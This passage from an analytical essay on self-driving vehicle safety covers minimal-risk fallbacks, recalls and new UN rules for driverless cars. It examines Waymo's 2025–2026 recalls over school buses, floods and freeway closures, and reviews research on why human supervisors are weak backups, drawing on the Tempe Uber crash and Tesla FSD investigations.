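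This is a strong guarantee, but it depends on the figures in the calculation. On snow, the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared. The car would then need 110 metres to stop, and if the simple controller took over 46 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 16 metres per second. Kroll and Berzins (2022) make the same point more generally in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Engineers may be able to prove that any learned behaviour within certain bounds is safe, but the proof depends on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

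The switch also needs data on where obstacles are. If it relies on the same learned recogniser as the complex controller, and the recogniser misses a pedestrian, the switch will not hand control to the simple controller. The pattern therefore protects much better against bad decisions than against bad perception, unless the switch has an independent sensor.

### When stopping is dangerous

The last safeguard in a driverless car is the minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach when it cannot continue driving. The car does not have to identify the fault to reach this state, so the safeguard works for many failures that nobody foresaw. Other machines need a different fallback. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal, because it would fall if it switched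 off in the air.

For a car, the usual choice is to pull over, or to stop in its lane if it cannot. Koopman and Widen show how either can go wrong. San Francisco's fire department had recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Some cars had stopped to avoid the risk of a crash but obstructed or delayed emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, but each created a risk that a count of collisions would miss.

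In another case, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but could not avoid a second impact. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Staying still would have been much safer, but a car that has stopped in front of a fire engine needs to move. No single fallback is right in both situations, and a car that has stopped because its software cannot interpret the scene cannot reliably choose whether to stay or move. Some companies let the car send a request for advice to a remote worker.

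Koopman and Widen suggest adding rules about the car's effect on other people. A car could leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software calculates no risk of a collision. It could also avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck, so that more cars do not get stuck there. These rules work regardless of why a car is in trouble, but someone must anticipate each type of situation, such as an approaching fire engine or a blocked street, to write a rule for it.

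### Corrections after an incident

When an incident reveals a previously unknown scenario, the quickest response is often to narrow the operational design domain. If cars keep braking hard under a particular bridge, the company can route them around it the same day, before anyone has found the cause. The restriction will prevent further incidents at that bridge, but perhaps not at a similar bridge across town.

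A software update can correct the fault itself in every car. If the fault is in a written rule, engineers can change the rule and examine what else depends on it. If it is in a learned component, they usually add examples of the new situation to the training data and retrain the component. Retraining may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the incident.

Developers check for such side effects with regression tests, which repeat scenarios that earlier versions faced. They need to examine each new failure separately, because an update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce dangerous ones. Suppose the old version failed 100 scenarios out of 10,000 and the new one fails 80. The update might have fixed 50 failures and introduced 30 new ones. If one of the 30 involves a child at a crossing, the company should not release the update, despite the better total. Passing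 every test also doesn't show that the system can handle scenarios outside the collection.

If a company does not act, a regulator may be able to force a recall, which for software can mean an update over the internet. In the United States, NHTSA can force one when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It usually looks for a specific defect or a pattern of incidents, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered a vehicle's total risk. A car with a very low crash rate can therefore still be recalled, as happened when one company programmed its system to roll slowly through stop signs. A recall can work even if nobody foresaw the fault, but the regulator generally has to wait for evidence of it.

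### Standards written for cars with drivers

Several of these difficulties arise because car safety standards have long relied on the driver. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) explain in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety* that, under ISO 26262, a hazard's risk depends on how often the hazardous event occurs, how severe the harm would be, and how easily people could control the situation. If the steering pulls slightly to one side, an alert driver will correct it, so the fault receives a lower risk rating. In an empty car, nobody is there to correct it. Monkhouse and colleagues add that automation may make drivers slower to notice and react, so the rating may be too low even with a driver present.

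Koopman and Widen argue that, besides correcting faults, drivers dealt with unexpected events, judged whether conditions were suitable, cooperated with other people on the road, and took responsibility for obeying the law. Engineers could leave these jobs out of their definition of safety because a person was doing them, but in a driverless car the machine has to do them all.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system should count as acceptably safe only if it meets a set of constraints, of which low total risk is just one. Suppose that 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 20 of them pedestrians, and that driverless cars would reduce the total to 50 but increase pedestrian deaths to 40. This would be a great improvement in total risk, but under the proposed definition the city could still reject the cars because they shift so much of the danger to pedestrians.

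The proposal's weakness is that a constraint can lead to more deaths. Rejecting the cars in this example would mean 50 more a year. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce a system's net benefit, but they don't give a method for deciding when the reduction is too large, and they call their definitions the start of a discussion. They are more convincing about why new definitions are necessary, because although engineers could read the existing terms more broadly, a company that wanted to comply cheaply would choose the narrowest reading.

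UL 4600 had already dealt with part of their criticism by including harm to property and requiring companies to keep learning after launch. The first global rules for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, go further in some respects. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management, monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and record data relevant to safety. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations to cover driverless vehicles, including those without steering wheels or pedals. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

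That emphasis suits machines whose failures nobody can list in advance, since a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. It also gives manufacturers more influence over the evidence, so its success depends heavily on how well the auditors can challenge that evidence. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which is stricter than matching an average that includes drunk drivers. The rules also require it to obey traffic law, one of the constraints Koopman and Widen wanted.

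A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries adopted identical texts under two treaties. Only the older treaty, from 1958, lets a vehicle made in one member country be sold in the others without further checks, and the United States, Canada and China do not belong to it.

Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their evidence if they can show that it is credible, which may be difficult. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that would catch debris in space. Monitors detected faults that the engineers introduced on purpose, but the limits of the physical hardware interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

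## A test of the fixes: Waymo's robotaxis, 2025 to 2026

Waymo filed five safety recalls for its driverless cars between December 2025 and November 2026. No car went to a garage, because Waymo owns the fleet and can remotely change its software or restrict where it drives. Each filing describes a defect and a remedy, so readers can trace a failure from the first incident to the fix and what happened afterward.

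| Filed | Recall | Vehicles | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |
| 6 May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater |
| 17 June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| 19 November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes |
| 19 November 2026 | 26E087 | 4,488 | Moving off against an officer's directions |

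### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to pupils who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so investigators thought similar incidents had probably already happened, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

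Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

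The danger came from combining the feature for giving way to buses with the new prediction method. The feature was sensible and had not caused this behaviour before, and the new method may well have been better in most situations. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander had a similar cause.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations for passing buses, though they had hit nobody. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), although some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026, but drove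 past it after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus was not signalling. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents but cannot regulate.) In STPA terms, the unsafe action was the same as before, but it arose from a different loss scenario, which the software update had not addressed.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

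Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly good evidence of improvement. In autumn 2025 its cars received 12 citations in 51 days, and at that rate they would have received more than two dozen during the school terms between April and early November 2026. But a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody sees it. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. If citations are a reasonable guide, the November 2025 update left much of the problem in place, and later changes removed most of it.

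### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that a flood swept a Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, and this was probably the same car. A better detector would not have helped, because the car had recognised the hazard and needed to respond to it differently.

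Waymo did not yet have software that would make the cars stop, so on the same day it narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA recorded this as an interim measure and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

The interim measure failed within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several cars got stuck. Waymo told AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, that the flooding had started before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, but added that such alerts are only one of the things it monitors. One passenger said her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, so its attempt to reach a minimal risk condition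 had taken it into the water. Waymo suspended service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and the pause in Atlanta lasted a week.

A restriction based on weather works only as well as the forecast, and it covers only floods that weather causes. AJC asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main, and Waymo did not answer. By mid-November, cars had also gotten stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there, according to a report linked in Binkowski's (2026) satirical column, *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain*.

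### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day.

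Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car with the first fault might, for example, swerve away from a slow lorry into a lane full of workers. All 13 incidents happened on three dates, as one would expect if cars running the same software met the same confusing closures.

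The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. It reached every car by 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Holt (2026) reported the return in late July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the domain to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off.

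On 6 November, another car had briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to overtake California Highway Patrol officers, until one of them blocked it. The officers were running a "traffic break", which means weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets, listed in Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. At the end of November Waymo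 was still working on a remedy, and staying off freeways was the only protection.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. But eleven incursions without an injury are weak evidence that incursions are safe. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about miles, applied to these incursions, shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of injury is below about one in four each time.

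Part of the difficulty is speed. At 70 mph a car needs nearly eight times the braking distance it needs at 25 mph, and it covers 31 metres every second it waits for advice, a delay that Andrew Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, mentions in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). Koopman blames Waymo's move to "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples instead of following engineers' rules. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he thinks such a system can mishandle details such as a gap between two cones. His explanation fits what happened in May, but he is inferring it from outside the company. Waymo's own explanation is that the software ranked hazards in the wrong order, which could also happen in hand-written software.

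### An officer out of sight and a child between cars

On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at a junction when an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives these details. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

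The incident near a school that looked most serious did not lead to a recall. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before impact. If so, braking had removed almost nine tenths of the car's kinetic energy.

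Although the car reacted quickly, 17 mph may have been too fast. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away, and it was school drop-off time. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators say they will examine whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. A careful driver might have slowed to walking pace before seeing anyone in the road. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has announced a conclusion.

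### Foreseeable failures and narrow fixes

A driving instructor could have listed most of these failures in advance, since learners have to know about school buses, floods, roadworks and police signals. Traffic breaks are less familiar, but the Highway Patrol uses them routinely, and any of its officers could have told Waymo about them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by his first one after moving to California, though he still slowed down and stayed behind the police. The hidden officer is a more specific case, but engineers could have found it by asking how a car might lose information it needs, as analysts do in the last step of STPA.

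The causes were harder to foresee. It would have taken unusual imagination to predict that designing a car to accommodate buses would make it drive past children. But Waymo could have caught the fault without predicting its cause, by running the August release through many simulated school-bus stops and counting how often the car left early. Koopman asks how a new fault of this kind could have got through validation. He adds that, if the behaviour was new, earlier safe miles were driven by different software and so were not evidence that the new software was safe. Waymo's filing confirms that the behaviour appeared with the August release.

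These cases therefore only modestly support the claim that learned systems fail in ways nobody listed. They are better evidence that a hazard can recur for a different reason after a developer has listed it, seen it happen, and corrected one cause.

Several of the fixes were narrow. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo worked on the cars' awareness of closures, but within a month other cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can hold back traffic anywhere. The hand-signal update concerned junctions, and Waymo completed it on the day that a car tried to pass the police on Interstate 280. Leaving the freeways altogether was the only measure that addressed every cause of the closed-lane incidents, including any still unknown.

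The record probably makes Waymo's corrections look worse than they are, because a successful fix is not followed by a second recall. The company has presumably corrected many faults that never made the news, and nobody has reported a repeat of the crash with the hidden officer.

### When to suspend a service

In late 2025 Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused because it believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. If so, a suspension could have led to more violations. Human drivers do break this law. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. But Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars passed stopped buses perhaps ten times as often as people do. Outsiders do not have the data to determine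 who is right.

The request was still reasonable because it covered only a few hours a day in a few places, and a mistake could have killed a child. Koopman also lists cheaper precautions, such as using safety drivers or checking online school bus trackers.

A reader of Koopman's article objected that a fleet that greatly reduces deaths and injuries may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument against withdrawing the whole service, given Waymo's low crash rates on city streets. It does not justify continuing freeway rides, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Passengers who lose freeway rides can still take the cars on city streets, so the main drawback is a longer journey.

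Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or to exclude the situation from its domain. The system would have to adjust points for distance, since a fleet that drives millions of miles a week would otherwise reach any human limit within days. A failure that recurs after a completed fix should count for more than its effect on the average, because it suggests the company has misunderstood the cause. Under such a rule, Waymo would have left the freeways in October, and California would not have had to act.

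The harder decision is when to return to freeways. Waymo had eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November, or one every 4.6 days. With the same amount of freeway driving, it would need about two weeks without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen tenfold. Both figures are too low if incidents come in clusters, as these did. The DMV has set no date and wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a safer way to collect that evidence as long as the specialists notice mistakes in time.

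## Why people are weak backups for reliable machines

Waymo's specialists sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car and must take over when it makes a mistake. Owners who use Tesla's supervised driving software have much the same job, and so do the operators of automated chemical plants. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and have mostly found that people do it poorly when the machine rarely fails.

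### The tasks automation leaves to people

Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered this ironic because those tasks include handling emergencies, which automation makes people less able to do.

One reason is that people lose skills they don't practice. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again, yet an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Accounts of the loss of Air France 447 in 2009 raise the same problem. Bainbridge also noted a concern that later generations of operators would never get the experience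 of running a plant by hand, which the first automated plants relied on.

Operators also lose situation awareness. In plants run by hand, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time for this and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought that people in many plants could not check a computer's decisions as it made them, because engineers had installed it to decide faster and better than people could. This applies less to driving, where anyone can recognize a person in the road and the more common problem is that the driver is not looking.

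### Watching for rare events

In Norman Mackworth's clock test, from the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step per second, and reported its rare double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. They still caught most of the double steps, so Bainbridge goes too far when she cites Mackworth's work for her claim that nobody can effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. But a safety driver who missed a quarter of a car's dangerous mistakes would be a poor safeguard.

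Grier (2003) describes evidence that keeping watch is hard work. People who do it report fatigue, restlessness and headaches, and their attention may lapse because they use up their capacity for sustained effort, rather than because the task is too easy. If so, telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long.

People who watch machines also become complacent and check less when the machine has usually been right. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a well-known test of this in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. The gauges had 16 faults in each ten-minute block. The software corrected most of them, and a person who spotted one it had missed had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers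 told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between those two levels. After the fourth of twelve blocks, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the constant group. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey gave overall averages of 82 per cent for the alternating group and 33 per cent for the constant group. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched off the software's fault detection. The constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

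People whose software always caught 14 faults did no worse than those whose software always caught 9. The researchers concluded that consistency, rather than high reliability, had made people complacent. But each subgroup had only about six people, too few to rule out a modest difference. Both versions also failed far more often than a modern car does. Even the better one missed a fault every five minutes on average, while a car that needed rescuing once in 10,000 miles would go about 333 hours between failures at an average of 30 miles per hour.

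Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people. They found the same difference between constant and varying reliability, but when watching the gauges was the only task, the difference disappeared and people caught the failures very efficiently. In another experiment, on simulated air traffic control, people with a computer aid were no worse at spotting the problems it missed than people without one. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on having something else to do. In principle, a person supervising a car has only one task, but many find another, such as looking at a phone.

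Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew simulated missions, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and the students knew the instruments were always right.

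### How long a takeover takes

Before a driver can take over, they must notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, and steer or brake. An alarm speeds up the first step but does not help much with the rest.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road.

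Most of the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and participants usually expect something to happen. Drivers on real roads may respond more slowly because takeover requests are rarer, or faster because the danger is real. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 in a Tesla on a public motorway, and found that the road drivers generally resumed control faster. But these takeovers were not emergencies, and the car prompted the drivers, so they did not have to notice a problem themselves.

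A car that does not detect its own mistake gives the driver no warning. Suppose it approaches a red light at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. To stop at the line, it would have to start braking 67 metres away if it braked gently, at 3 metres per second squared, or 29 metres away if it braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who expects gentle braking has no sign of trouble until the car passes the 67-metre point, and then has 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to realise that it is not stopping and brake hard. An attentive driver could do this, but a driver who braked earlier to be safe would often be stopping a car that was about to stop by itself.

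### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
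| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is not moving | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | |
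| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the operator was the main protection in an emergency, and Uber expected her to intervene if a collision was truly imminent but not if the software had merely misjudged the scene. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

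The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert and handed back control, and she took over in three seconds. She was able to respond to an alert, but the one before the crash came far too late.

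The operator's television watching was a more serious failing than the lapses in Parasuraman and colleagues' laboratory, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter it. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, although it seldom checked its camera recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second person from each car. With so many operators breaking the same rule, Uber had good reason to think the job itself was part of the problem.

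### Tesla's supervised driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle an ordinary journey, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. American regulators are investigating whether the software and its warnings give drivers a fair chance to keep watch.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, when it was examining nine crashes, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. FSD should warn the driver when its cameras cannot see well, but according to *Feds Question Using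 Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA found evidence that it can miss poor visibility and that some drivers were not warned in time. Low sun and fog also make it harder for people to see, so the driver and the cameras may fail at the same time.

A second NHTSA investigation, into traffic violations, began in October 2025 with 58 reports about cars using FSD, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some drivers may not have been watching, and others may have waited too long for the car to brake.

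Driver attention is also at issue in a crash near Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed part of a freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, they will want to know why the car's driver monitoring did not respond to a sleeping driver.

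Sometimes a person's intervention may be the problem. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, and early reports said the car had been using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Four weeks later, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver in a fatal crash, probably the same one, had overridden the software. A record that the software was engaged shortly before a crash therefore does not show who was in control at the moment of impact.

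Outsiders often cannot check the details of a crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deaths found in federal filings, but officials had redacted parts of the records. Crash lists also cannot show how often drivers prevented a crash.

### Evidence that supervision can work

Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. Over 12 months in North America, cars using FSD travelled 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 collisions serious enough to set off an airbag or similar device, or one per 6.0 million miles. Teslas that people drove themselves, with automatic emergency braking and similar aids, had one per 2.0 million miles. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so collisions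 still count against FSD when the driver takes over at the last moment.

With so many collisions, chance cannot explain a threefold difference. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD might explain part of it, because they may switch it off on difficult roads or in bad weather. If a driver sees trouble early and takes control ten seconds before a crash, the crash counts as manual driving. The figures are still good evidence that ordinary people supervising this software crash far less often than the laboratory results might suggest.

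Tesla's figures describe driver and software together, so they do not show how much the driver contributes. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 per cent of them, so it crashes once per million miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, the mistakes will come every 100,000 miles. But if the driver then relaxes and catches only 90 per cent, the car will still crash once per million miles. Complacency need not be this severe, and where it is milder, better software still reduces crashes. To judge whether the driver is an effective backup, a regulator needs to count the mistakes the driver catches as well as the crashes.

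Human operators do sometimes prevent a worse crash. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's test cars, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the car's lane. The test car hit a parked car instead, which was probably a much better outcome. When an operator avoids a collision entirely, there is usually no investigation, so accident reports make people look like worse backups than they are.

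Some researchers think human factors has generally paid too much attention to human weakness. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field treats variation in how people work as something to eliminate or control, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. This argument is persuasive for people who are doing a job, but less so for people who are only watching, because they have fewer chances to adapt. The Uber operator who avoided the oncoming vehicle also faced an emergency that any driver would recognise at once, whereas the operator in Tempe would have had to realise that the car was not going to react to a woman it had detected.

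### Why unforeseen failures are harder to catch

If engineers know when a machine is likely to fail, they can tell its operator when to pay attention. If a car's automation works poorly in low sun, the car can alert the driver at sunset, and the driver can practise for those conditions. Neither warning nor practice is possible for a specific failure that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge pointed out that trainers cannot simulate an unknown fault, and that even a predictable fault may have effects nobody has seen.

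A driver who knows that the car makes one dangerous mistake per 10,000 miles still doesn't know when the next one will happen, and the lower the rate, the more often checking the road will seem pointless.

People can partly make up for this by learning from experience where a machine has trouble. But they tend to expect it to have trouble with the same things they do. The woman in Tempe was crossing a road with street lights, and nothing blocked the view of her, so a person would have seen little reason for the car to have difficulty. A software update can also make a driver's experience out of date overnight. Someone who had watched Waymo's cars wait properly for school buses in July 2025 would have had no reason to expect them to stop doing so after the August release.

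Training can still help if it teaches general strategies. Bainbridge recommended giving operators practice at solving problems with the information they have, since written procedures cannot cover everything. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. For drivers, a useful general strategy is to slow down whenever the car's behaviour is hard to explain. This often works even if the driver doesn't know the cause, but the driver must first notice that something is odd.

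### Ways to keep people ready

Driver monitoring, in which a camera checks where the person is looking, addresses the most obvious problem, inattention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a system that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. Such a system could have interrupted the operator in Tempe many times before the crash. Uber also put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and reduced the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. The NTSB thought the monitoring and the second person began to correct the weaknesses in Uber's oversight.

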